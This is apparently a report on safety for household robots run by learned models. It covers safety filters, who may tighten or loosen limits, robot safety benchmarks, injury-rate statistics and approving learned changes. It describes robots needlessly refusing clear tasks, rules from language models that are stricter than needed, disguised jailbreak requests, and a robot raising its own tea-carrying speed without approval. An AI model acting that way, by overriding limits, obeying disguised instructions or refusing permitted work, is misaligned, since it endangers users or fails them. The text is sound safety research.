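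The backup can be less skilful than the policy, but it must take over early enough to recover. As the policy learns to move the robot faster and closer to people, the backup can recover from fewer situations. The monitor therefore needs an up-to-date estimate of how well the robot brakes with its current load and on its current floor.

Engineers often calculate the recoverable states in advance, assuming that they know exactly how the robot moves. Rai, Meier and Shih (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, start with a deliberately cautious set and update it as the robot gathers data about its own motion. That suits a home robot whose wheels may grip less well on the daughter's rug. Because the limit changes as the robot learns, an assessor has to examine the updating method as well as the limit at delivery.

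### Limits that depend on what things are

A distance limit is the same whether the robot is holding a wet sponge or a cup of water, and whether it is near a laptop or a chopping board. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds knowledge of these differences to a barrier filter. The system takes 50 to 200 images of a scene, builds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects and queries a language model, GPT-4o, about each object near the one in the gripper. It turns the answers into three kinds of limit. It may forbid a region, such as the space above a laptop when the arm holds water, reduce α so that the arm approaches something fragile more slowly, or discourage rotation of a cup.

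The team tested the filter on a physical Franka arm that a person steered by remote control, with 40 trajectories for each method. When the arm carried a cup of water near some books, a conventional filter that only prevented collisions let it break the semantic limits 65% of the time, on average. The semantic filter allowed no violations. The team also tested it in a kitchen with five learned policies, a closer match to a home robot. It blocked one policy from putting a metal cup in a microwave and another from putting a spray can on a stove. The filter did not slow users down in a small study of people moving bottles by remote control. They completed 132 tasks an hour with it and 120 without it.

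The experiment counted violations of rules that the language model had supplied, so the zero violations show that the filter enforced those rules, but not that the rules were right. Brunke and colleagues checked the rules separately against more than 50 known constraints. The model found 99% of the constraints that should apply, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. In a home, the 40% that were unnecessary could make a robot annoyingly cautious. The team also reworded its queries until the answers were accurate enough, so the figures may overstate the model's accuracy.

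The scenes stayed still unless the robot moved something, so the experiments did not cover a tea round in which a child runs into the kitchen. The limit on rotation was a penalty rather than a strict rule. It reduced the median rotation speed by about 75%, but a strong enough command could still tilt the cup.

CORE sets its rules while the robot is moving, without a map prepared in advance. A vision-language model identifies safe and unsafe regions from the camera image, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or the line between two traffic cones. Other software locates those regions in the image and marks them on a floor plan, and a barrier filter keeps the robot out of the unsafe ones. In 60 simulated runs, half of them designed to lead the robot somewhere unsafe, CORE behaved correctly in 95%. A filter that only avoided obstacles behaved correctly in 50%, because it prevented none of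 the unsafe runs.

In the 30 trials on a physical four-legged robot mentioned earlier, CORE acted correctly 26 times. It let the robot enter an unsafe area in two of the 15 hazardous runs and blocked two of the 15 harmless ones, once because the model had set a rule that was stricter than necessary.

Delay is also a problem for a robot in a small flat. The vision-language model takes about 4.1 seconds to interpret an image, and the example robot, moving at 0.5 metres per second, would travel about two metres in that time. Some of CORE's simulated failures happened because the correct rule came too late. The method assumes that the robot recognises a dangerous area before entering it. Its statistical guarantee also assumes that the area within four metres of the robot is clear at the start. Under that guarantee, at least 90% of journeys will be safe if the estimate of how often the system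 detects hazards is correct. A robot that brought tea once a day could meet that standard and make 36 unsafe trips a year.

### Valid limits and viable ones

Tsai and colleagues distinguish a protection's validity from its viability. A protection is valid if the limits in force still express the safety requirement, given the current situation and what happened before it. It is viable if the robot still has a justified way to satisfy those limits.

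The cup example shows how correcting an invalid limit can leave the robot unable to satisfy it. A rule to brake 0.56 metres from a person is valid for an empty cup but not for a full one. Suppose the robot notices that its cup is full only when it is 0.7 metres from the woman, and corrects the braking distance to 1.04 metres. The new limit is valid, but at 0.8 metres per second the robot is already too close to satisfy it by braking gently, so it must either risk hitting her or brake hard and risk spilling tea on her.

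In their version of this case, Tsai and colleagues would have the robot first avoid hitting the person and then limit the spill. That order makes sense for a cup of water, but spilling scalding tea might do more harm than a slow bump from a padded robot, unless the bump knocks over someone frail. The right priority depends on the drink and the person, and the manufacturer should settle it before selling the robot.

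Most of the useful measures make the robot act sooner. A slow model that interprets the scene can give a fast filter a few simple values in advance, such as "full, hot, brake at no more than 0.4", so the filter does not have to wait for the model when someone steps out. Tsai and colleagues warn that the filter needs enough of this context, and that a requirement must keep its meaning when software translates it from words into numbers. A robot can also slow down when it predicts that it is about to lose its last safe option.

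When the robot cannot tell whether the cup is full, the cautious choice is to assume it is. Tsai and colleagues take this approach to unresolved facts in general. In the lamp and pitcher case, for example, the robot would stay within limits that are safe whether or not the cord is caught. The drawback is that the robot would sometimes carry an empty cup as slowly as a full one.

### Limits that adapt to the user

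A robot that never injures anyone may still frighten people. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, compare this with driving, where some people prefer a slow, cautious style that others find frustrating. They propose a filter for each user, learned from demonstrations that the user labels as safe, risky or unsafe. Users can relabel old demonstrations as they gain experience, without recording new ones. To save effort, the robot would mostly ask for labels on movements near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where people are most likely to have changed their minds.

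This is a proposal without experiments, and it would loosen limits as trust grows. Growing trust may also be why the woman in the example stopped watching the robot. The design therefore depends on a second part of the proposal, in which the user's filter works alongside existing safety filters. If the robot may make only movements that both allow, the permitted set is

S = S_baseline ∩ S_user.

The woman can then make the robot more cautious than the baseline and later undo that, but she cannot make it less cautious than the baseline. In her first weeks with the robot, she might ask it to keep 1.5 metres away when it carries a full cup at 0.8 metres per second. By autumn she could reduce the distance to 1.04 metres, but not to 0.7.

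Speaking is easier than labelling demonstrations. Ravichandran and colleagues describe earlier systems that accept spoken or written rules, such as staying away from the kitchen, and turn them into regions that a filter enforces. The results depend heavily on the rules. The CORE team's system succeeded in 98.3% of simulated runs when the team supplied the correct rules for each place in words, but it prevented only about one in six unsafe runs when a language model wrote general rules without seeing the place. A user who says "keep back" when the mug is too close gives useful feedback, but the robot must also work out whether she means this trip, this mug or every visit to her chair.

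Some people may not want the robot to approach or speak to them at all. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, call the missing check "initiation authorization". They argue that many robots treat a high score for someone's apparent interest as permission to speak. Their alternative starts with small actions that are easy to take back, such as turning the robot's head and then its body towards the person. The robot may speak only if

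e ≥ τ(ρ)

and the person has also shown sustained attention. Here e is the interest score, and the threshold τ depends on ρ, a setting that makes the robot bolder or more reserved.

Meng and Cruz built this method for speech on a humanoid called ARI and tested it by replaying one recorded encounter at a doorway. Their method waited about ten seconds before having the robot speak, compared with about three for a simple threshold. One recording cannot show which delay the person would have preferred, and they have only proposed a user study. They also left reaching and approaching for future work, although an unwanted approach with a hot mug could do more harm than an unwanted greeting.

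Making a robot wait for eye contact before it speaks could be dangerous if a manufacturer applied the method to all speech. A woman with poor sight may never make eye contact, so the robot might not remind her to take her tablets. Medicine reminders and urgent warnings need a separate rule that lets the robot speak without first having her attention.

### Who may loosen a limit

Meng and Cruz leave open whether the user, the operator, the platform or a regulator should decide how bold the robot is. The same question arises for every limit that someone can change. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars the robot from one room but lets guests ask it to fetch things. If a guest asks for something from that room, the robot can treat this as a request but not as a change to the rule. Similarly, the robot may learn of a new danger from a warning label, but whoever wrote the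 label should not gain control of the robot.

Current vision-language-action models generally make no such distinction, and Tsai and colleagues argue that putting a safety rule before the instruction does not give it protected authority. They propose separate inputs for the task and the protection, and a check outside the model on who may change the protection. They also want exceptions to be narrow, so that permission to enter one room does not weaken unrelated rules. It is unclear whether a model would maintain the separation after further training, which is another reason to keep the check outside it.

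A reasonable principle for a home is to let almost anyone make the robot more cautious temporarily, but to let only a few people make it less cautious. The table applies this principle to the example flat.

| Limit | Who may tighten it | Who may loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum speed and force | The woman, below the manufacturer's cap | The manufacturer, after new tests |
| Distance from people with a full cup | Anyone nearby, for that trip | The woman, but only down to the tested baseline |
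| Rooms the robot may enter | The woman | The woman or someone she has authorised |
| Places where it may leave tablets | Any adult in the flat | The woman or an authorised carer, but not while a child is visiting |
| When it may start a conversation | The woman | The woman; urgent warnings are exempt |

The last column does not include the learned policy. When the woman thanks the robot for bringing her tea quickly, it may treat this as evidence of a preference when choosing a speed within the limits, but her thanks do not authorise a shorter stopping distance. The grandchild may tell the robot to stop but not to race. Even temporarily tightening the limits needs some control, since a child who enjoys shouting "stop" could keep the woman from getting her tablets.

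Buying the robot should not by itself entitle the daughter to decide how close it comes to her mother. If the mother's memory fails, who decides depends on consent and on carers' roles. The robot also has to know who is speaking. If it cannot tell, it should treat the speaker as a guest.

### Separate guardrails or better models

Some researchers would make robots safe mainly by improving the model itself. They argue that a model that learns enough about people, objects and consequences will behave safely, just as training on human feedback has made chatbots less likely to produce harmful answers. They also propose teaching safety from the earliest stage of training, so that it shapes everything the model learns about the world.

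In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept that such training improves typical behaviour but argue that it is insufficient. Catastrophic accidents matter most but are rare in training data, so a model learns least about them. If the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing outside it stops the robot from acting on that mistake. They propose separate guardrails that the model cannot bypass and that engineers can test and update independently. One layer monitors perception, plans and movements for risk. A second rejects unsuitable plans and, as a last resort, corrects physically unsafe commands.

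They also argue against relying on any single guardrail. A filter that checks distances cannot detect when handing over a knife is inappropriate, while a language model that can is too slow and unreliable to prevent a collision. Neither can ensure that the robot seems predictable and trustworthy to the person living with it.

Tsai and colleagues answer the argument for more capable models differently. They agree that better perception, memory and control are necessary. But every robot has some task it cannot finish, and it can still be safe when it fails to finish one. For example, if a robot carrying tea cannot get past a visitor, it may still be able to put the mug down out of reach, which would be a safe non-completion. *HazardArena*, discussed in the previous section, adds evidence that capability does not ensure safety, since its models completed more hazardous tasks as they became more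 skilled at safe ones.

The physical experiments give some support to both sides. Neither Brunke's nor Ravichandran's team saw its barrier filter fail to enforce a correct limit. The failures in CORE's trials came from errors in interpreting the scene, which better models should reduce. On 100 test images, the larger version of Google's Gemma 3 model identified 88% of safe and unsafe regions correctly, compared with 75% for a smaller version. But Qwen3-VL 30B, another large model, also scored 75% and took 26.6 seconds per image, so a bigger model is not necessarily more accurate or quick enough.

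In a position paper, Kim and colleagues call separate guardrails "necessary", but these experiments can't establish that because none of them compares a guarded robot with an equally capable one that had safety built into its training. A separate guardrail may also miss the same hazards as the robot's policy. If both use one smeared camera, both may miss the child. A separate distance sensor would help detect the child, but it wouldn't help the robot recognise that the tablets on the side table are medicine.

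For a home robot, the case for keeping safety limits separate from the learned policy is strongest when the harm can be described by something measurable, such as speed, force or stopping distance. Engineers can test those limits without knowing what the policy will learn next year. A model that interprets scenes can then add restrictions but should not be able to remove the physical ones. If it wrongly decides that tea is dangerous near a bookshelf, the woman has to fetch her own mug. If it overlooks the child, the robot still has to keep its distance while carrying the tea, but the physical limits would not stop it from leaving the tablets within his reach.

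## Testing before the robot enters a home

Before the example robot reaches the flat in January, a tester can check that its speed cap holds, watch what it does when someone steps into its path and estimate how often it spills tea. The tester cannot know that this household will later have a rug, a walking frame and a visiting four-year-old, or that the robot will learn to hurry. But they can include changes like these in the tests and work out how much they could conclude if the robot passed without a failure.

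### Four kinds of test

A tester can describe a situation to the robot's model and judge its answer, run the robot's software in a simulator, put the physical robot in a mock-up home, or let volunteers use it while a trained person stands ready to stop it. Costs generally rise in that order.

| Test | Cost | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Lowest: a computer can run thousands in a day | Whether the model recognises a danger and chooses a safe response | Whether the robot's movements match the answer |
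| Simulation | Computing time, and work to build scenes and set how fragile each object is | Movements, contacts and damage over thousands of runs | Whatever the simulator models badly, such as how a startled person moves |
| Mock-up home | Robots, staff and a reset after every trial | Physical sensing, braking, grip and spills | The variety of real homes |
| Supervised trials | Highest: someone watches every hour | How people and the robot react to each other | Rare injuries, and what happens when nobody is watching |

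Physical trials are slow because results vary from one attempt to the next. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers have to repeat each trial, that resetting the scene is expensive and that hardware can fail. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead used simulation, running each robot policy 50 times on each of 50 kitchen tasks, for a total of 2,500 runs per policy. If each physical trial took ten minutes, including the reset, 2,500 trials would occupy a mock-up kitchen for about 417 hours.

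The choice of test should depend on the hazard. A written scenario can first check whether the robot knows not to leave tablets near a child, followed by a test in a mock-up room with an empty pill box and a child-sized dummy. Spilled tea needs a physical test early, because many simulators do not model liquids. No dummy reproduces how a woman with a walking frame steps aside, so testing for that hazard requires volunteers, but only after the robot has passed the other tests. Sinha and colleagues point out that recording dangerous situations to train a robot may itself endanger people. Testing may do the same, so Tsai and colleagues would start in simulation, use harmless substitutes such as water and padded obstacles in physical tests, and give someone an independent way to stop the robot.

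### Benchmarks that score answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. Google DeepMind has published a series of safety benchmarks for robots under the name ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the original version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They explain that it is hard to provoke dangerous behaviour safely in physical robots. Their benchmark asks models about situations described in text or shown in pictures, some of them drawn from injury reports. According to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a model's score is the share of cases in which its verdict, safe or unsafe, matches the one people gave. The score doesn't measure how a robot behaves, so a model could correctly judge that leaving pills near a child is unsafe while the robot it controls still leaves them there.

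ASIMOV-2.0, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has three parts. The first tests whether a model can judge how severe an injury would be and whether an action would make it better or worse. The second tests whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift. The third uses video, which was AI-generated according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), to test whether a model notices a developing danger and when it would step in. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a constraint violation rate of at least 30% when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the figure is a baseline and does not describe current systems. Jindal and colleagues conclude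 that several gaps remain before models can meet the standards that grade safety functions by reliability.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that plans a robot's work and sends commands to the model that moves it. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, whether it predicts if a task is possible, and whether it asks for human help when unsure.

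ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November, tests whether a disguised request can get a robot to do something dangerous. News reports give different results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of attempts, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5% for 1,500 prompts, which means that about 18 still worked on Gemini 4 Argon. Both sets of figures come from Google, and neither article explains the difference.

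Infobae also reports that in the company's own evaluations, safe completion of tasks rose by 43% when people were nearby. The improvement is hard to judge without a starting rate, since it could be from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%. Google DeepMind cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a general page about its robot models, that their ability to stop when a person approaches "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a family should not rely on it to protect a grandchild.

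### Benchmarks that score movements

Simulated benchmarks run the policy itself, so they can detect a robot that completes a task by doing damage. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object, and the robot, a health value that starts at 100. At each step, an overloaded part loses

Λ × max(load − threshold, 0),

where the threshold is the load it can bear and Λ says how quickly it breaks beyond that. An egg has a low threshold and a high Λ, and a saucepan the reverse. Similar formulas cover heat and liquids. The benchmark has 32 household tasks in two simulators, and most of them offer a tempting shortcut that risks damage.

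Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, in simulation without any training on the tasks. It opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but in only 4% without causing damage. It turned on a stove in 88% of runs, and in 8% without damage. Across the eight tasks reported, safe completion ranged from 0% to 32%. These percentages depend on fragility values that users set by hand, and the benchmark tracks damage to objects and the robot, not injuries to people. In a small test on a physical arm, policies trained only on low-damage demonstrations behaved unsafely in 3 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for policies trained on demonstrations recorded without damage feedback. This suggests the simulated damage signal is useful outside the simulator, at least for shelving a cereal box and pouring water.

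SafeManip looks for broken rules instead of broken objects. Its rules describe how events must follow one another over time, such as

always (grasped → (stable until released)),

which means that once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot lets go. Ten such rules cover eight kinds of hazard, including collisions, contamination and reaching into a half-open drawer. A robot that does more has more chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues calculate

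violations per opportunity = V / N,

where N counts the events that bring a rule into play and V counts the times the robot broke it.

SafeManip tested seven models on 90 simulated tasks. On the 40 simpler tabletop tasks, models that succeeded more often were also safer. On the 50 kitchen tasks, models that succeeded more often were less safe, but this result rests on only five models and was not statistically significant. It does not establish that skill makes robots less safe, but it does show that a success rate cannot stand in for a safety score. In plating and serving food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity, compared with about 0.06 for all runs together, so some robots reached the goal through unsafe contact. SafeManip reads object positions and contacts directly from the simulator, while a tester in a mock-up kitchen would have to measure them with sensors,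 which are prone to error.

### Benchmarks on physical robots

*Inspect Robots* (2026) describes software for testing language models that control robots. The team gave a two-armed robot four unsafe instructions from the RoboHarm benchmark, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick, and recorded how often six models refused. Four of the six refused in most trials, but not all, to mutilate a human-shaped object. Setting up each benchmark took less than two days, so even a small manufacturer could run a test of this kind.

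Refusals can depend on what the robot sees. In tests by the group Robocurve, robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of trials, and in 88% when researchers blurred the camera images, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. The article does not define the threshold, but the increase is a good reason to repeat every refusal test with a smeared lens.

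*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a physical robot. In some tasks the robot should refuse, and in others it should find a safer plan. Other tasks introduce a hazard partway through, include a malicious instruction or require the robot to remember earlier events. The team tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With the team's own safety layer added, four of the six caused no harm in the physical-robot tasks.

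| Benchmark | Size | Scoring rule | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0, 2025 | Three parts: injuries, physical limits, video | Correct judgments and respected limits | At least 30% of constraints broken by every leading 2025 model |
| ASIMOV-Agentic, July 2026 | Planning decisions | Unsafe commands refused, help requested when unsure | None in the launch announcement |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak, November 2026 | 1,500 prompts | Disguised requests resisted | 98.8% or 99.5%, depending on the report |
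| SafeManip, May 2026 | 90 simulated tasks | Violations per opportunity | On kitchen tasks, about 0.03 for the shortest and 0.075 for the longest |
| OopsieVerse, June 2026 | 32 simulated tasks | Completion without damage | 0% to 32% for GR00T on eight tasks |
| RoboHarm instructions in *Inspect Robots*, October 2026 | Four instructions, physical robot | Refusals | Four of six models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object |
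| RoboRisk, November 2026 | 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks | Harm and task performance | No harm from four models on the physical robot, with an added safety layer |

The scores cannot be ranked against one another, because refusing a prompt, leaving a door undamaged and keeping a stable grasp are different achievements. They also leave out much of what happens in the example flat. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews existing benchmarks and finds none that scores how well physical robots carry out real users' wishes across sessions. It also finds none that tests whether a physical robot intervenes in time, measured from when the danger appears.

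### Clean scenes and used kitchens

A benchmark usually restores the scene before each task. Tsai and colleagues call this stateless testing and contrast it with stateful testing, where each task starts with the scene as the previous task left it. In the flat, the robot might serve breakfast, leave a mug near the edge of the side table and drip water in the hall. When the woman then asks for her tablets, the robot has to cross a wet floor and find a clear spot beside the mug. Testing it only on fetching tablets in a tidy flat would not show whether it can do this.

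Small leftovers add up. If each chore has a 2% chance of leaving a hazard behind and nobody clears it away, the chance that at least one is waiting after 20 chores is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Twenty separate tests from a clean scene would never include that situation, because the tester would remove each hazard before the next test began.

The robot can also carry over effects of earlier tasks, such as bleach on its gripper or a note in its memory that a cloth is clean. RoboRisk's memory tasks and SafeManip's contamination rule test for some of these. In SafeManip, a single contamination led to an average of 1.15 to 1.96 violations, because the rule applies until the robot sanitises whatever it contaminated. Huang and colleagues attribute these high rates to how the tasks are scripted, so the rates are weak evidence of which model is more careful.

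Some leftover hazards are hard to see. Tsai and colleagues point out that a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. A simulator may track the temperature while the robot receives only pictures, distances and the positions of its own joints, as in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated competition in household tasks. A fair test gives the robot only what the product's sensors could measure. If those sensors cannot distinguish hot from cold, the design has a fault that more training may not fix.

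Results from stateful tests are harder to compare, because two robots will make different messes. In a simulator, the tester can save one mess and start both robots from it. The tester can also change a single earlier event, such as whether the robot finished rinsing the cloth, and run the rest again. In a mock-up home, staff would have to rebuild the mess from photographs. Testing the same tasks from both a tidy home and a mess is useful, because the drop in score shows how much the robot depends on someone else tidying up.

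### Searching for failures

REALM, a benchmark that Tsai and colleagues cite, varies 15 factors, such as viewpoint and object properties. Even three settings for each would give 3¹⁵ combinations, or about 14 million. Most would be harmless, so a tester who picked scenes at random could spend weeks without seeing the robot fail.

A directed search uses each result to choose the next test. It needs a score for how close a run came to failure, because a plain "safe" or "unsafe" result doesn't show which changes bring the robot closer to failing. For the tea round, the score could be the distance left over after an emergency stop. Suppose the robot travels at 0.8 metres per second with a full cup and needs 1.04 metres to stop without spilling. A simulated person steps out two metres ahead, which leaves 0.96 metres to spare. The program tries several small changes and keeps the worst, in which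 the person steps out at 1.2 metres and only 0.16 metres remain. It then varies that scene by making the floor slightly wet, which limits braking to 0.3 metres per second squared. The robot now needs 1.31 metres and cannot stop in time.

Programs such as VerifAI already steer simulations towards cases where a system breaks a rule, and FATE-VLA uses learned predictions of failure to choose its next tests. Tsai and colleagues propose starting such searches from realistic chores and past accidents, then directing them towards cases where the robot causes physical harm or is running out of safe options.

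A directed search cannot show how often a failure will occur in homes, because it deliberately seeks out conditions that cause failures. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, that does not mean that one tea round in 20 will go wrong. Some failures may also come from faults in the simulator, so someone should reproduce the worst cases in a mock-up home. If the search finds no failures, this is reassuring only about the factors it could vary. For example, a search that never changes the user's walking speed will not find the failure involving the walking frame.

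### Scoring an unfinished task

A robot that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test containing only dangerous instructions. Tsai and colleagues want testers to distinguish safe non-completion from unsafe failure and needless refusal. The results from OopsieVerse and SafeManip justify adding unsafe completion, in which the robot finishes the task but damages something or hurts someone along the way. The table gives invented results for two robots, each asked to bring tea 100 times.

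| Outcome | Cautious robot | Bold robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | 60 | 85 |
| Safe non-completion: a visitor blocks the hall, so it sets the mug down out of reach | 15 | 4 |
| Needless refusal: the hall is clear, but it will not go | 25 | 1 |
| Unsafe completion: it delivers the tea after clipping the walking frame | 0 | 6 |
| Unsafe failure: it spills the tea on someone | 0 | 4 |

The bold robot delivered tea 91 times and the cautious robot 60, so a ranking by deliveries puts the bold robot first, even though it endangered someone ten times. The cautious robot harmed nobody, but it needlessly refused one trip in four, and its owner might go back to carrying hot tea herself. To tell a needless refusal from a sensible one, the tester has to know whether the robot could have finished the trip safely. Testing the robot in pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard helps with this.

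Published results rarely break down both finished and unfinished runs by safety. OopsieVerse's simulated scores separate safe from unsafe completions but do not separate safe from unsafe unfinished runs. In its physical trials, policies trained on low-damage demonstrations completed the task safely in 65% of trials and behaved unsafely in 15%, so the remaining 20% must have been unfinished but safe.

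Test results should record human help separately. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues that scoring only whether a model accepts or refuses a request is not enough, and its test includes the choice between recovering alone and handing over to a human. If a supervisor grabs a mug just before it tips, Tsai and colleagues would record a rescue and not credit the robot with preventing the spill.

They would also score whether the robot still had a safe way out at every moment. A robot that passed the woman too closely with a full cup would lose marks even if it delivered her tea without incident, whereas a score based only on outcomes would count the trip as a success.

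### The proposed arena

Tsai and colleagues propose a physical arena in which robots would do household tasks while organisers introduced dangerous conditions identified in simulation. They suggest an annual competition to give researchers a shared target and let the public see progress. The paper reports no trials. They base the proposal on BEHAVIOR and on RoboCup, which tests service robots in varied, realistic home settings.

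An arena would reveal problems that simulators miss, such as a gripper that slips on a wet handle. It would also let someone other than the manufacturer score the robots. However, makers would soon learn to prepare for its rooms. Zhou and colleagues recommend an evaluator whose tasks the improving system cannot read, train on or change. They add that once the evaluator gains new tasks, old and new scores are not comparable unless testers run the older robots again or keep some tasks fixed. For an arena, those fixed tasks would have to stay secret, which conflicts with a public competition. The arena also would not measure injuries directly. Tsai and colleagues warn that force, temperature and spilled water are stand-ins, and that nobody should present them as direct evidence about harm to people.

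### How many hours without an injury

Benchmark scores are percentages, but injuries have to be far rarer than one in a hundred. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Most of those mistakes would hurt nobody, so the tester also needs to know how often the robot injures someone.

Suppose injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

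P(no injury) = e^(−λn).

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. After n hours without an injury, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. To claim less than one injury in 100,000 hours, the tester needs

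n = 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 injury-free hours.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes no more than one injury per 100,000 hours of use takes about 300,000 hours of testing without an injury. One robot working two hours a day would take about 411 years to do this. A thousand robots would take 150 days, and supervising them would cost €9 million at an illustrative €30 an hour. If one injury occurred during testing, the requirement would rise to about 474,000 hours. The target itself is modest, because 10,000 robots used for two hours a day at that rate would injure about 73 people a year.

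The same rule works for trips or tasks. After 1,000 tea rounds without a scald, the true scald rate could still be three in 1,000, or about one scald a year for a woman who has tea every day. If Zhu, Zhao and colleagues ran each of RoboRisk's 13 physical tasks once, a model that caused no harm in those 13 runs could still cause harm in about one in five such tasks.

The calculation assumes that the hours come from a robot with the same software, settings and memory as the one the family will use. This stops being true once the robot adapts. Hours spent carrying tea at 0.3 metres per second provide little evidence about a robot that has learned to carry it at 0.5, and after a year 1,000 robots may each have learned different habits.

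It also assumes the same mix of homes, people and tasks. The rug, the frame and the grandchild would each break this assumption. Adaptation can also raise the risk indirectly, because a more capable robot is given harder chores and a woman who is used to it stops watching. The number of homes matters as well as the number of hours. If one home in 100 has a dangerous layout, a trial in 100 homes has a 37% chance of including none of them, however long it lasts. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 homes. Finally, the hours must be independent and someone must notice every injury. Robots with identical software share its faults, so a thousand of them in similar flats can all miss the same danger.

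A manufacturer can't test every habit a robot might learn, but it can test the most extreme behaviour that the robot's fixed limits allow. If a safety filter caps the speed and enforces a stopping distance for a full cup, the tester should run the tea round at those limits instead of at the gentler January speed. The results then also apply to any learned speed between the January speed and the cap, provided that slower trips are no more dangerous. Before delivery, a tester can also feed the robot several months of simulated thanks, complaints and owner's lessons, then repeat the tests as the manufacturer would after a real change. This would probably have revealed the hurried tea round.

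## Approving updates and learned changes

Tests before delivery cover the robot as it leaves the factory and the most extreme behaviour its limits allow. After delivery, someone has to decide whether to approve changes as they arise. Suppose the manufacturer of the example robot sends an update every month, while the robot keeps adjusting the speed at which it carries tea. Engineers examine each update before releasing it, but nobody approved the robot's own increase from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second.

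### Freezing the robot or letting it learn

A manufacturer can freeze the robot's software and settings at delivery, allow only updates that it has tested, or let the robot learn at home within bounds. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, set out the case for freezing before they answer it. Engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, list the ways it fails and measure how well it performs before anyone depends on it. A frozen robot would still carry the tea at 0.3 metres per second in September, and every hour of use would add evidence about the same policy.

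They reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe, because its circumstances change. The robot's surroundings change, partly through its own actions, people want different things, and situations arise that the training never covered. The policy then gets worse or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. In their test environment, friction builds up in a pendulum's joint until a fixed controller fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. A home robot with a fixed policy and a worn wrist would have a similar problem, since the same command would no longer produce the same movement.

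This is a good argument for changing the robot after delivery, but a weaker one for letting it learn unsupervised in a home. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that still receive reliable feedback on their performance, and the woman's thanks do not measure how safely the robot carried her tea. They accept that feedback in a home is sporadic at best, even for a robot vacuum cleaner, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. Their two commercial successes are a code-completion tool and Lyft's matching of drivers with passengers, where most mistakes waste a little of someone's time.

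*ARC*, a preprint from the company Wybe Labs, proposes a permit system under which robots that learn more freely may do less without supervision.

| Learning mode | What may change | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| LM0 | Nothing | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM1 | Tested updates only | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM2 | The robot also learns on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| LM3 | Robots learn from one another's data | A2, supervised tasks, unless each site controls the changes |

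A frozen robot sits at the same level on the scale as one with tested updates, which fits the point that freezing brings its own dangers. A reasonable arrangement for a home is to change model weights only through tested updates and let the robot learn a few settings within ranges the manufacturer has tested. The example robot could learn to bring tea at any speed up to, for example, 0.4 metres per second, but could not exceed that limit however often the woman thanked it.

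### Recording a change and tracing its effects

The manufacturer cannot assess a change that nobody has recorded. A useful record gives the old and new values, the date, what prompted the change, and the policy, safety filter, fallback and hardware in use at the time. For the tea round, an entry might read "full-cup speed raised from 0.30 to 0.32 metres per second on 12 May, after repeated thanks". A software version number is not enough, because two robots with the same version may hold different memories and so behave differently.

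Each entry also needs a comparison with the last approved value, because small changes can add up. Ten increases of 0.02 metres per second take the robot from 0.3 to 0.5, but each looks trivial compared with the one before. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no agreed way to audit changes a robot has already made to itself. They find such changes easier to audit when they are kept outside the main model weights, for example in a small added module or in a reward written as readable code.

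The next step is to identify which safety claims the change affects. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the safety case links each claim to the tests and assumptions behind it, an engineer can trace a change to the claims that need new evidence. The table shows these claims for three changes to the example robot.

| Claim in the safety case | Faster tea | New model weights | New gripper |
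|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop for a person without spilling a full cup | Affected | Affected | Affected: the cup may sit or swing differently |
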